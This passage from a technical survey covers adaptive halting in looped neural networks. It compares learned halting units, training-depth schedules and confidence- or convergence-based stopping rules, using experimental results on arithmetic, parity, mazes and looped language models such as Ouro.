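If a forced exit after the halt step gives the right answer, and not just by a lucky guess, the network stopped too soon.

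*PAR* is an unusually clear case because its models apply one move per step and the researchers know exactly when each run should end. The table compares results for several ways of using the halting unit's probability, averaged over six models trained on lists of up to 32 moves.

| When the run ends | Accuracy on 512 moves |
|---|---|
| At step 512, chosen by the researchers | 93.2% |
| At the first step with a probability above 50% | 77.8% |
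| When 6 of 8 consecutive steps are above 50% | 92.9% |
| When 8 of 8 consecutive steps are above 50% | 90.3% |

Stopping at the first high score lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Forcing the models to exit at step 512 recovered those answers, so the models could compute them. *PAR* attributes the loss to brief spikes in the score before the list is finished. Longer runs have more steps at which a spike can occur. If each step had a 0.05% chance of a false spike, about 1.5% of runs on 32 moves would stop too early, compared with 23% of runs on 512 moves. A halting unit can therefore look almost perfect at the training lengths and still fail often on much longer inputs.

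The 6-of-8 rule returns the answer from the first step of its window, so the confirmation steps can't make that answer worse. Requiring all eight scores to be high performed slightly worse, because a single low score could delay stopping until the answer had degraded.

The right window length also depends on the halting unit. When the researchers added a unit to already trained models by fine-tuning, its score stayed high for only about two steps, so the longer windows failed to trigger a stop. Stopping at the first high score worked as well as stopping at step 512.

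Another remedy would be to teach the network to keep its final answer once it reaches it, so that stopping late does no harm. *PAR* tried this by training on extra steps, which preserved accuracy at lengths seen in training but reduced it to below 1% at 16 times the training length.

On most tasks nobody knows in advance the right step to stop at, but researchers can count how many errors come from early stops. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) does this for several networks on Sudoku and mazes. TRM, a small recursive network, stopped before its cap on 85.8% of the Sudoku puzzles, and 2.37% of those answers were wrong. Of its roughly 16 errors per 100 puzzles, about 2 came from stopping early, and in the other 14 it ran to the cap without finding the solution. On mazes, TRM stopped early 99.9% of the time, and nearly all of its errors were early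 stops on a wrong path.

The unit stopping too early could thus explain at most about an eighth of TRM's Sudoku errors, but it could explain almost all of its maze errors. The paper doesn't report whether later steps would have corrected these errors. Both results come from standard test sets, so the proportions could differ on problems harder than the training data.

### Stopping cues tied to length

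A halting unit might learn that inputs or runs of a certain length are usually finished by a certain step. If that step stops increasing at the length of the longest training inputs, the network will stop too early on longer ones.

The best evidence for such cues comes from networks that decide when to end a piece of text. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) compared networks that learned to output an end marker with networks that never saw one. When both kinds were made to produce outputs of the correct length at test time, the networks trained without the marker did much better. They worked well at 10 times the training length when closing brackets, and they improved on the others by 40% on a difficult test that involved translating commands into sequences of actions.

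Stopping too soon can't explain this difference, because the researchers overrode the networks' stopping decisions. Learning to predict the end changed the hidden states. Some networks arranged their states by position in the sequence, although the task didn't require it. Others got stuck in one region of states once the end marker became the most probable output.

This comparison establishes the effect for output length. It is only an analogy for the number of steps in a looped network, and the available step counts are partly evidence against the same effect there. In the addition networks of Ibrahimli and colleagues, the halt step kept rising beyond the training lengths. Kuo and colleagues found the same with a learned stopping rule on binary addition: the probability of stopping shifted smoothly toward later steps as the numbers grew. These halting units may still have used length as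 a cue, but if so, the cue carried over to longer inputs.

### Confidence in a wrong early answer

A halting unit may also stop too early because the state already looks finished. Training could encourage this by requiring the final answer at every step, including steps too early for the network to have computed it. *PAR* tested this kind of training on single questions about lists of up to 16 moves. The models extrapolated to only about twice the training length, while models trained to output the arrangement reached so far at each step extrapolated to at least 16 times the training length.

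Early guessing is probably only part of the problem. When the researchers removed the reward for early guesses by asking for the final answer only at the last step, extrapolation was still unreliable, ranging from less than the training length in one run to eight times that length in another.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examines the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network that solves puzzles. Its state tends to settle at the first resting point it reaches, and some resting points correspond to false solutions. A halting unit could easily stop at such a state as if the puzzle were solved. Halting on a confident wrong answer is premature only if the state would have moved on. Otherwise, running longer wouldn't help, and the error counts as inability to solve the puzzle.

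*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* found the opposite of early confidence in networks trained on arithmetic expressions of up to 10 operations, which stayed uncertain for more steps on longer expressions. However, these networks had no halting unit during training, and the reported averages could hide a minority of inputs with confident wrong answers. Early confidence remains a conjecture as an explanation for premature halting on harder inputs.

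### Feedback between the halting unit and the block

PonderNet weights each step's prediction loss by the probability of stopping there, so the halting unit also affects how much the block learns from each step. Suppose that early in training it gives step 1 a probability of 60% and step 2 a probability of 40%. Step 1 then has 50% more influence on the block, so its answers are likely to improve faster. As they improve, training then raises the probability of stopping at step 1, which reduces step 2's influence further. In the extreme case, the network always stops at the same step and learns nothing from the others.

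Kuo and colleagues suggest that this feedback may explain the instability of a PonderNet-style network in their experiments, but they did not test it. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Closing the Loop*. They trained language models with up to four steps, and in some runs the halting unit learned early to stop after the first step almost every time. The later steps then received no training signal, and the model continued to train as an ordinary transformer.

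Two settings determined whether this happened. One was $\beta$, the strength of the penalty that keeps the stopping distribution from concentrating on one step. The other was warmup, which makes the first weight updates small and gradually increases their size.

| | Without warmup | With warmup |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ = 0.05 | Collapsed until the run ended after 2,267 updates | Stopped at step 1 about 90% of the time for some 500 updates, recovered by update 1,500 |
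| $\beta$ = 0.15 | Collapsed, recovered within about 1,000 updates | Did not collapse |

The ordinary prediction loss did not reveal the collapse while it was happening. Marchenko and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the stopping distribution itself.

They also tried to interrupt the feedback directly. When they converted an existing language model into a looped one with three steps, the halting unit abandoned the middle step, and the prediction loss there rose to about 10 nats. They then changed the training loss to

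$$(1-\epsilon)\sum_t p_t\,\mathcal{L}_t \;+\; \frac{\epsilon}{T}\sum_t \mathcal{L}_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and three steps, every step keeps at least 1.7% of the weight, however rarely the unit chooses it. This was enough to keep the loss at the middle step low.

The experiment confirms that a step deteriorates when the halting unit gives it little weight. The formula makes it plausible that the unit then gives the step even less weight, but this effect is harder to isolate. The runs also don't establish that this feedback causes early stops on harder problems, because Marchenko and colleagues measured the collapse on the training text.

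ACT can collapse too, though its time penalty may be the main reason. *LT2* reports that small changes in the penalty's weight can make a looped language model stop after one step on every token, or run to the step limit on every token. Preliminary experiments showed this instability, so *LT2* uses a fixed number of steps in training.

Another way to break the feedback is to train the block first. *RecurTrace* (2026) does this, then freezes the block and trains only the halting unit, so the halting unit can't affect what the block learns. It also requires at least two steps, so the model can't collapse to one, though such a low minimum would help little on a problem that needs 30. The order of training matters, because *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* found that a new halting unit did not help once the block had been trained jointly with an old one.

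### Four ways to choose the training depth

Kuo and colleagues studied how the choice of steps in training affects harder inputs. Their looped transformer repeats a block of three layers and has no position labels. They trained it on inputs shorter than 20 and tested it at nine lengths from 20 to 60, in intervals of five. For each method they trained 32 networks on binary addition and 18 on each of three other tasks:

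- Dyck-1, a formal-language task with nested structure;
- Unique Set, which asks for each symbol once, in order of first appearance (a, b, a, c, b becomes a, b, c);
- Copy, which asks the network to repeat its input.

The four methods differ in the step at which training scores the answer. The fixed schedule always uses step 20. The length-matched schedule, from Fan and colleagues, uses step $n$ for an input of length $n$. The randomized schedule picks a step at random from $n-5$ to $n+5$, limited to between 1 and 20. In RL-Halting, the network learns which steps to use.

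RL-Halting averages the state over all positions and computes one hazard per step for the whole input. In training, the network draws a halt step $\tau$ from the resulting distribution $\pi$, and the block learns only from the answer at that step. The reward $R$ for the halting unit is the negative of the prediction loss. Its weights $\phi$ move in the direction

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi(\tau \mid x),$$

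where $b$ is a running average of recent rewards. If the answer at step $\tau$ was better than usual, stopping there becomes more likely. Extra steps cost nothing. The reward has only one addition, a small bonus for entropy, which keeps the probability spread over several steps.

Without the bonus, the network stopped at nearly the same small number of steps every time. One reason may be that a new halting unit often starts with a roughly 50% chance of stopping at each step it reaches, so about 94% of its first draws fall in the first four steps. Because the block learns only from the steps that the unit selects, this initial bias toward stopping early could then reinforce itself.

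Oracle accuracy on the longer sums, over the first $n+2$ steps, was 12.5% without the bonus, 45.0% with a bonus coefficient of 0.001 and 31.4% with 0.1. So the collapse had also damaged the block, and running the network longer at test time could not repair it. A network that stops too early throughout training can end up unable to use later steps.

### Oracle accuracy and policy accuracy

Kuo and colleagues compared oracle accuracy with policy accuracy, which counts only the answer at the step where the stopping rule halts the model. At test time, the fixed schedule stops at step 20, and the length-matched and randomized schedules stop at step $n$. RL-Halting stops at its most probable step, up to a maximum of 30. The table gives percentages averaged over the nine longer lengths. The last column is the standard deviation of oracle accuracy across training runs, in percentage points.

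| Task | Method | Oracle | Policy | Gap | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Fixed | 34.2 | 17.8 | 16.4 | 7.4 |
| | Length-matched | 22.1 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| | Randomized | 30.9 | 29.6 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| | RL-Halting | 45.0 | 39.2 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Dyck-1 | Fixed | 84.6 | 51.8 | 32.8 | 23.8 |
| | Length-matched | 66.6 | 34.2 | 32.4 | 33.3 |
| | Randomized | 88.2 | 85.4 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
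| | RL-Halting | 97.5 | 93.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Unique Set | Fixed | 66.1 | 24.4 | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| | Length-matched | 78.5 | 64.5 | 14.0 | 17.5 |
| | Randomized | 73.2 | 68.8 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| | RL-Halting | 82.8 | 77.5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Copy | Fixed | 62.3 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| | Length-matched | 68.7 | 43.8 | 24.9 | 13.2 |
| | Randomized | 55.9 | 54.4 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| | RL-Halting | 43.2 | 41.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

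RL-Halting had the highest oracle and policy accuracy on addition, Dyck-1 and Unique Set. Its results varied least between runs on all four tasks. It had this advantage on addition even though the length-matched and randomized policies could run for up to 60 steps and based the number of steps on the input's length.

The gap measures how much accuracy a network loses by stopping at the wrong step. For the fixed schedule on Unique Set, this loss is larger than the policy accuracy. But the gap includes late stops as well as early ones, so it is only a rough upper limit on the loss from stopping too early. A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign, because a network with no right answers at any step would have a gap of zero.

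Copy comes close to this problem. RL-Halting's gap there is only 1.9 points and its runs vary little, yet its policy accuracy is 13 points below the randomized schedule's. It is also slightly below the length-matched schedule's, even though that schedule loses 25 points through its choice of step. RL-Halting reliably learned a computation that doesn't extend well to longer inputs, so a better stopping rule would barely improve its accuracy.

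Kuo and colleagues reward the halting unit for low loss on inputs shorter than 20, with no added reward for computations that also work at length 60. On Copy, using the number of steps with the lowest training loss may have led the block to learn a worse solution.

### How much the 30-step limit explains

RL-Halting's policy could choose at most 30 steps, and six of the nine test lengths are longer than 30 digits. If addition needed one step per digit, the policy could have solved only the sums of 20, 25 and 30 digits, and its average could not have exceeded 33.3%. It scored 39.2%, so it must have solved some longer sums in 30 steps or fewer. Even if it solved every sum of up to 30 digits, it must also have solved about 9% of the longer ones.

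By the same calculation, the policy solved at least 90% of the Dyck-1 inputs of length 35 to 60, so the limit can't have mattered much on that task.

The oracle result shows that better halting could have improved the addition networks' accuracy only slightly. The oracle always picked the best step, with up to 62 available on the longest sums, and reached only 45.0%. Removing the 30-step limit and choosing perfectly would therefore have added about 6 points to the policy's accuracy of about 39%.

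This estimate may be slightly too low. For sums of 20 and 25 digits, the oracle searched only the first 22 and 27 steps, while the policy could go to 30. The policy could therefore have beaten the oracle there, which would hide some of its losses on longer sums. Average oracle accuracy was still at least 90% at 30 digits. If it was also that high at 20 and 25, the hidden loss is at most about 2 points. (The two averages also come from partly different sets of runs, which adds some uncertainty.)

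Most misses on longer sums therefore occur because the networks fail to compute the answer within $n+2$ steps. The 30-step limit and poor choices of step together account for perhaps 6 to 8 points. Testing the same networks with a limit of 62 would separate these two causes, although a higher limit can also change which step is most probable under the rule.

### Why varied depths make training more reliable

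With the fixed and length-matched schedules, training scores a given input at only one step. Kuo and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the gradient at step $k$ into two parts:

$$G_k = \bar G + \xi_k.$$

Here $\bar G$ is the part nearby steps share, and $\xi_k$ is the part specific to step $k$. If training always uses the same step for an input, $\xi_k$ keeps pushing the weights toward a computation that works only at that step. The $\xi_k$ terms tend to cancel out when the step varies.

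Suppose that each $\xi_k$ has a size of at most $B$, and that the inner product of any two of them is at most $\rho B^2$. Averaging over $m$ steps then leaves a squared error of at most

$$B^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

The randomized schedule usually covers 11 steps. With $\rho = 0$, averaging reduces the limit on the squared error to 9% of $B^2$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the limit falls only to 55% of $B^2$, because the step-specific parts largely point the same way.

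Under this explanation, the benefit comes from training at several depths, and random selection is only one way to do that. Kuo and colleagues tested this by training networks on the average loss over the same window of steps, with no random choice. The variation between runs was 3.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the randomized schedule and 9.9 for the length-matched one. Policy accuracy was 26.2%, slightly below the randomized schedule's 29.6% but far above the length-matched schedule's 14.3%.

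Training at neighboring steps also encourages the network to give the same answer at all of them. With the randomized schedule, predictions changed less from step to step, and right answers lasted over a wider range of steps. A policy that stops slightly early or late therefore loses little accuracy, which probably explains why the gap on addition fell from 7.8 to 1.3 points.

Kuo and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the link between input length and number of steps in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed schedule uses 20 steps at every length and its runs varied too. When they randomized that schedule to between 15 and 25 steps, the variation fell from 7.4 to 4.7 points, while oracle accuracy stayed at 34.2%. Training with a single number of steps therefore seems to cause some of the variation, even when that number doesn't depend on length.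 Giving every run the same initial weights, or the same order of training data, did not remove the variation either.

On addition, accuracy rose when Kuo and colleagues randomly varied the number of steps by up to 5, but fell again when they varied it by up to 10. The gradient argument implies only that runs will become more alike. The direction that nearby steps share may still lead to a computation that fails on longer inputs, as it apparently did for RL-Halting on Copy.

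### PonderNet's collapse and success on addition

Kuo and colleagues also trained a PonderNet-style network on binary addition. Its oracle accuracy on longer sums averaged 29.4%, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points between runs, the highest of any method they tried on this task. The network often ended up stopping at nearly the same step every time.

Yet Ibrahimli and colleagues' 20-digit network, the 34-digit adder, succeeded with the same kind of loss, and Banino and colleagues had consistent success with it on parity. The loss itself therefore doesn't make collapse inevitable. The two addition experiments differ in many other ways:

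| | Kuo and colleagues | Ibrahimli and colleagues, 20-digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Binary, leading digit first | Decimal, ones digit first |
| Output | All digits at once | One digit at a time |
| Halting | Apparently once for the whole input | Separately for each digit |
| Control on the stopping distribution | Entropy bonus, weight 0.01 | Pull toward a prior mean of four steps, weight 0.01 |
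| Block | Three layers, input added at every step | One layer, input only at the start |
| Training cap | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Training examples | 6.4 million | 41 million |
| Learning rate | Falls from the start | Warms up for 500 updates |

Separate halting for each digit may be the most important difference. When one halting decision covers the whole sum, a preference for step 5 reduces the training weight on every later step. In the decimal network, the ones digit can stop at step 5 while the 20th digit still trains the block at step 25, so a preference that forms on the easy digits would interfere less with training at later steps. Writing the ones digit first should also help.

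The warmup is another plausible reason, since it prevented collapse in the language models of Marchenko and colleagues. How training controls the stopping distribution could matter too. A geometric prior pulls it toward a particular shape, whereas an entropy bonus only rewards spreading the probability out. No experiment has yet changed these features one at a time.

The results are also closer than they look. On Kuo and colleagues' scale, a network that adds perfectly up to 30 digits and fails on everything longer would score 33%. The decimal network would score somewhat more, since it stays reliable up to 34 digits and then declines gradually. The PonderNet-style network averages 29.4%, which is not much lower.

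The clearer contrast is in reliability, but the decimal experiment offers limited evidence about it because it used only three networks for each range of lengths. If 30% of runs collapsed, a set of three would have no collapses about a third of the time.

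## Confidence and convergence as signals to stop

A looped network can give an answer after every step, and each answer comes with probabilities. Experimenters can stop a run without a halting unit, either once one answer's probability is high enough or once the answer stops changing. Such rules have no weights and play no part in training, so they can't affect which steps the block learns from. Experimenters still have to choose a threshold, and one that works on easy problems may not work on harder ones.

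### The formulas and an example

After step $t$, the network gives each possible answer $k$ a score $z_t(k)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_t(k)$. Confidence rules use one of three quantities:

$$H_t = -\sum_k p_t(k)\ln p_t(k), \qquad C_t = \max_k p_t(k), \qquad M_t = z_{t,(1)} - z_{t,(2)}.$$

The entropy $H_t$ is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. The top probability is $C_t$, and the margin $M_t$ is the gap between the two highest scores. The run stops when the entropy is low enough, or when the top probability or margin is high enough.

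Convergence rules compare a step with the one before it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) = \sum_k p_t(k)\ln\frac{p_t(k)}{p_{t-1}(k)}, \qquad \lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert, \qquad \lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert.$$

Convergence signals measure how much the probabilities, the scores and the hidden state $h_t$ change from one step to the next. The run stops when the change is small enough, which can't happen before step 2.

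Suppose a network has to find the remainder when (2 + 2) × 2 is divided by 3. The right answer is 2. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Step | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Entropy | Margin | KL from previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.06 | – |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.18 | 0.25 |
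| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 3.46 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 3.87 | 0.002 |

A rule that requires a top probability of 90% stops at step 4 with the right answer, as do rules that require an entropy below 0.3 or a margin above 3. A rule that requires a KL divergence below 0.01 stops at step 2 and answers 0, because the network's prediction has barely changed, even though it is still uncertain. Requiring both a KL divergence below 0.01 and an entropy below 0.3 gives the right answer at step 5.

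Confidence rules also avoid one limit of learned halting, which is that small hazards add up until they end a run. A confidence rule depends only on the current step, so if the top probability stays at 60%, a rule with a 90% threshold continues to the step cap, whether that is 10 steps or 1,000. The drawback is that a single spike in confidence ends the run, as a spike in the halting score did in *PAR*.

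### Choosing the most confident step afterwards

Fan and colleagues used confidence to choose a step after the run had finished. They ran the network up to a maximum number of steps and then took the answer from the step

$$T = \arg\min_{t \le T_{\max}} \Big(-\sum_{l} \ln \max_k p_{t,l}(k)\Big),$$

where $l$ runs over the positions in the answer. The sum is lowest at the step where the network is most confident in its answer as a whole. Schwarzschild and colleagues had earlier picked steps in much the same way on mazes, with the same drawback that the whole run has to finish first. Fan and colleagues mention a version that would stop at the first sufficiently confident step, but their main results use a step count supplied by the experimenter.

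The rule has two forms. One adds up the confidence over all test inputs of a given length and picks a single step for the whole group. The other picks a step for each input separately. On addition, copying, multiplication and listing unique symbols, the two worked almost equally well, because the networks kept their answer for a while after reaching it. On parity and on counting the ones in a bit string, the answer did not settle, and picking a step for each input worked less well.

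A likely reason is that a single input gives a noisy signal. If the right answer appears only briefly, a wrong step with slightly higher confidence can be chosen instead. Averaging over thousands of inputs removes most of this noise, but it works only if all inputs of the same length need the same number of steps, so it can't help when their difficulty varies.

### Fixed training weights instead of a halting unit

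*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* tested whether learned halting is necessary. Its networks evaluated arithmetic expressions with up to 10 operations and gave the remainder after division by 23. They could take up to six steps, and the input had no separate marker of its length.

Some of the networks had no halting unit. Their training loss was

$$\sum_{t=1}^{6} \pi_t\,\ell_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the prediction loss at step $t$ and the weights $\pi_t$ are the same for every expression. The weights were either equal or geometric. With the geometric setting $\lambda = 0.3$, the six steps had weights of about 30%, 21%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 17%, so training rewarded early answers but never ignored a step. The other networks learned a halting unit together with the block, using PonderNet's loss.

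The table gives the lowest average number of steps at which each combination reached a given accuracy, over three training runs. For the halting units, the researchers also picked the best penalty strength $\beta$.

| Training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Geometric weights | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Geometric weights | Same step for all inputs | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
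| Linear halting unit, uniform prior | Halting unit | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Two-layer halting unit, uniform prior | Halting unit | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |
| Linear halting unit, geometric prior | Halting unit | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Two-layer halting unit, geometric prior | Halting unit | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

With geometric weights and the margin rule, the networks reached 98% accuracy in 1.5 steps on average. Networks that learned a halting unit with the same prior never reached 98%. The 1.5-step average uses the threshold that worked best on the test expressions, so a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

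The margin rule explains only part of this difference. The networks with geometric weights reached 98% even when every expression stopped at the same step, so their blocks must have computed better answers. In one comparison at step 6, a network trained with geometric weights got every expression right, while one trained with a halting unit got 76.1%.

The halting units responded to difficulty and were more likely to stop late on longer expressions. Forcing the model to exit at those later steps showed that its answers there were often still wrong.

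### Freezing the network

A poor halting unit and a poor block can produce the same outward behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers froze trained networks and fitted new halting units to their states. A new unit could change when the network stopped but not what the block computed.

On networks trained with fixed weights, the new units stopped early and came close to the accuracy of the last step, so a halting unit of this kind can learn a good stopping rule. On networks originally trained with a halting unit, the new units did no better than the old ones. This held for both linear and two-layer units. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* concludes that the main problem is the states that joint training produces, not the halting unit's ability to read them.

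The test doesn't show which feature of joint training is harmful. The weights on the steps differ between inputs, change during training and can fall almost to zero, and any of these could be responsible. The size of $\beta$ also matters, because a very large $\beta$ would force the stopping distribution to match the prior, and the block would then train on the same loss as with fixed weights. The experiments with the geometric prior only went up to $\beta = 0.1$, so stronger penalties might have produced better states.

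Fixed weights can cause trouble too. At $\lambda = 0.7$, which put 70% of the weight on the first step, the networks' later states deteriorated. Such a setting could look efficient on easy problems while weakening the steps that harder problems need.

The researchers repeated the comparison on the parity of 1 to 40 bits. Every method scored between 98.7% and 99.6%. Networks with fixed weights and a top-probability rule took 1.24 to 1.30 steps on average, and those with halting units took 1.42 to 2.37. The smallest of these differences is within the variation between training runs, so the parity results mainly show that the simple rules can match learned halting. Predictions stayed uncertain for more steps on longer strings, but no string was longer than those in training.

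### Expressions with more than 10 operations

A stopping rule for harder problems needs a signal that changes with difficulty. The researchers measured how consistently each signal ranked expressions within the training range by number of operations, using a correlation where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Signal | Equal weights | Geometric weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Margin | 1.00 | 0.98 |
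| KL divergence | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Hidden-state movement | 0.35 | 0.69 |

Movement of the hidden state was the least reliable, and its correlation also varied most between training runs.

They then tested the networks trained with fixed weights on expressions with more than 10 operations. The networks stayed uncertain for more steps on these expressions, their margins grew more slowly, and their hidden states tended to keep changing for longer. The pattern was clearer with geometric weights than with equal ones.

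A confidence rule would therefore probably let the networks run longer on these expressions. But *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* measured only the signals. It doesn't report how often the networks got the longer expressions right under a stopping rule, and it warns that accuracy may be lower outside the training range. High entropy can mean that the network needs another step or that it will never find the answer, and a confidence rule keeps the network running in both cases.

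### Why a stable prediction can be unfinished

Kohli and colleagues found that convergence alone is a poor signal to stop on their chains of facts. They started from the rule in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) of stopping once the KL divergence between two successive predictions falls below a small threshold. This rule often stopped too soon, when the prediction had barely changed from one step to the next but its entropy was still high, as at step 2 of the arithmetic example.

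They therefore required both conditions at the same step:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) < 0.01 \quad\text{and}\quad H_t < 3.00.$$

The entropy condition is fairly loose. If the entropy is in nats, a value of 3.00 corresponds to probability split evenly among about 20 of the 200 entities. The condition mainly prevents the network from stopping when it has hardly narrowed down the answer.

With the same KL threshold, the combined rule can never stop earlier than KL alone, because it adds a condition. Kohli and colleagues plot the average number of steps against the number of hops and report that the combined rule matched steps to chain length better. It also gave better accuracy overall. They give the step counts only in this plot, so the increase per hop is hard to state precisely.

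A prediction can also stay stable because the computation hasn't reached it yet. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* measured when each output reached its final value in networks that track a state through a list of moves. As in the addition networks of Ibrahimli and colleagues, the correct outputs spread along the list at a steady rate that depended on training. Networks trained with one step per move finished about one position per step, and those trained with half as many steps finished about two. An output far down the list may therefore change very little for many steps, and a rule that checks only this output could stop long before the computation reaches it.

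Watching the whole list would avoid this error and automatically allow more steps for longer lists. But waiting too long can also reduce accuracy. In networks trained with few steps, average accuracy on lists of 32 moves fell from 97% at step 16 to 78% at step 48.

Rules based on the hidden state have the same weakness as the stability rule Veerabadran and colleagues tried, because some states never settle. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* shows states that follow a repeating orbit and others that drift steadily in one direction. For such states, a strict threshold may never stop the run, and a loose one can stop it while the state is still changing direction.

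Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, proposed measuring the change between successive updates instead:

$$a_t = \lVert (h_t-h_{t-1}) - (h_{t-1}-h_{t-2}) \rVert.$$

Their rule stops once $a_t$ has been below a threshold for two steps in a row. In a small language model, prediction quality stayed almost constant as they loosened this threshold, while a rule based on the size of each update lost quality sharply. Much of this improvement may come from waiting for a second low value rather than from the formula for $a_t$. At the angles they measured between updates, two updates of equal length $s$ give an $a_t$ between about $0.84s$ and $s$, so the two rules measure nearly the same thing.

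### Confidence rules in pretrained language models

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* also compared the rules with the built-in halting unit of Ouro, a four-step looped language model, using two released versions and six multiple-choice benchmarks. In the 12 resulting comparisons, the best simple rule was more accurate than the halting unit in five and used fewer steps in seven, but did both in only three. The halting unit was more accurate and used fewer steps in two. Most differences in accuracy were below one percentage point, and each comparison comes from a single run.

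The fixed-weight networks had a far clearer advantage on arithmetic than on Ouro, perhaps because their training had also shaped the block. On Ouro, the researchers could change only the stopping rule.

The method of choosing thresholds can change which halting method saves more computation. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) trained a small classifier on signals such as entropy and top probability to predict whether Ouro's answer would still change. The thresholds were meant to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. When the estimate of that loss had to allow for sampling error, the classifier saved 5.3 percentage points more of the computation than Ouro's halting unit, but without that requirement it saved 2.2 points less. The classifier also had no demonstrated advantage over an untrained KL rule.

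Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, found a larger advantage for the KL rule in a small language model. The rule matched the quality of eight steps with an average of 4.94, while a linear classifier trained to predict whether the next word would still change needed 7.99. Logan attributes the difference to the classifier reading only one state, while the KL rule compares two predictions. A halting unit usually reads one state too. The main result comes from a single training run, although a smaller model showed the same pattern.

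These signals don't necessarily follow difficulty as people judge it. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined eight models on mathematics problems at five difficulty levels. The number of times a model changed its leading prediction per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels. A harder problem may need more written tokens without making each token harder to predict. Within arithmetic, however, one model changed its prediction more often as the numbers got longer, from 1.3 times per token for one-digit numbers to 1.7 for three-digit numbers.

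### Do thresholds hold on harder data?

A confidence threshold still works on harder problems if answers with a given confidence are about as likely to be right as they were on the training data. Otherwise, the model may stop too early or too late.

The network may be less confident on harder problems even when it is right, and then it runs too long. In *CEEBERT* (2024), a text classifier that can stop at different layers became less confident on reviews from sources outside its training data, so its old threshold no longer suited them. Similarly, the margin peaks lower on longer chains of facts, so it might never reach a strict threshold set on short chains, and the network would run past the step with the best answer.

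The network may also stop too soon because it is confident in a wrong answer. On Social IQa, a benchmark it had not trained on, Pagadala's classifier stopped early on most questions and lost 3.26 percentage points of accuracy, although its thresholds were meant to keep the loss within one point. Ouro's own halting unit kept its loss within one point. However, Social IQa differs from the training benchmarks in topic and isn't simply a harder version of them.

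Confidence can also shift at depths not used in training. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six steps instead of its usual four and measured the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. In the smaller model, the gap was 0.087 at the last step and 0.057 at the best step.

Older work on networks with several exits found the same weakness. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* (2022) tested image classifiers on degraded pictures. Confidence became less reliable at every exit, and the practical stopping rules fell further behind an oracle that picked the best exit. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) acknowledges that its confidence-based method handles unfamiliar data poorly.

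Statistical calibration doesn't guarantee reliable stopping on harder problems. *LYNX* (2025), a method for ending written reasoning early, sets thresholds that keep the share of wrong early exits near a chosen level. This guarantee assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and problems harder than any in the calibration set violate that assumption.

The best evidence that a threshold can still work on harder inputs comes from Kohli and colleagues, who used the same two thresholds for every chain length, including chains longer than those in training. Their rule stopped reliably in three training runs of the network trained with varying step counts. They don't report how they chose the thresholds, so short chains alone might not have led to the same values. One could test this on the arithmetic networks by choosing a threshold on expressions of up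 to 10 operations, applying it unchanged to longer ones with a higher step cap, and comparing each halt step with the answers from forced exits.

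## Stopping decisions in language models

A looped language model can learn how many steps to run on each token, and a model that writes out its reasoning can learn when to stop writing. Both decisions are harder to judge than those on parity or mazes, because researchers can rarely measure how much computation a question requires.

### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro, a family of looped language models that Zhu and colleagues released in October 2025, has models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Its halting unit, the exit gate, outputs a hazard for each token after every step, as PonderNet's does. The token stops once the cumulative probability of stopping reaches a threshold that the user chooses. Even a hard token gets at most four steps unless someone raises the cap.

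Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In the first, they trained it together with the block and added an entropy bonus to keep the stopping distribution spread out. Without the bonus, they explain, feedback between the gate and the block would make the gate collapse onto the last step, because later steps usually predict better. (The language models of Marchenko and colleagues collapsed the other way, onto step 1.)

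In the second stage they froze the model and trained only the gate. If $I_t$ is the amount by which step $t$ reduced a token's prediction loss, or zero if it didn't, the gate's target probability of continuing after step $t$ is

$$w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big).$$

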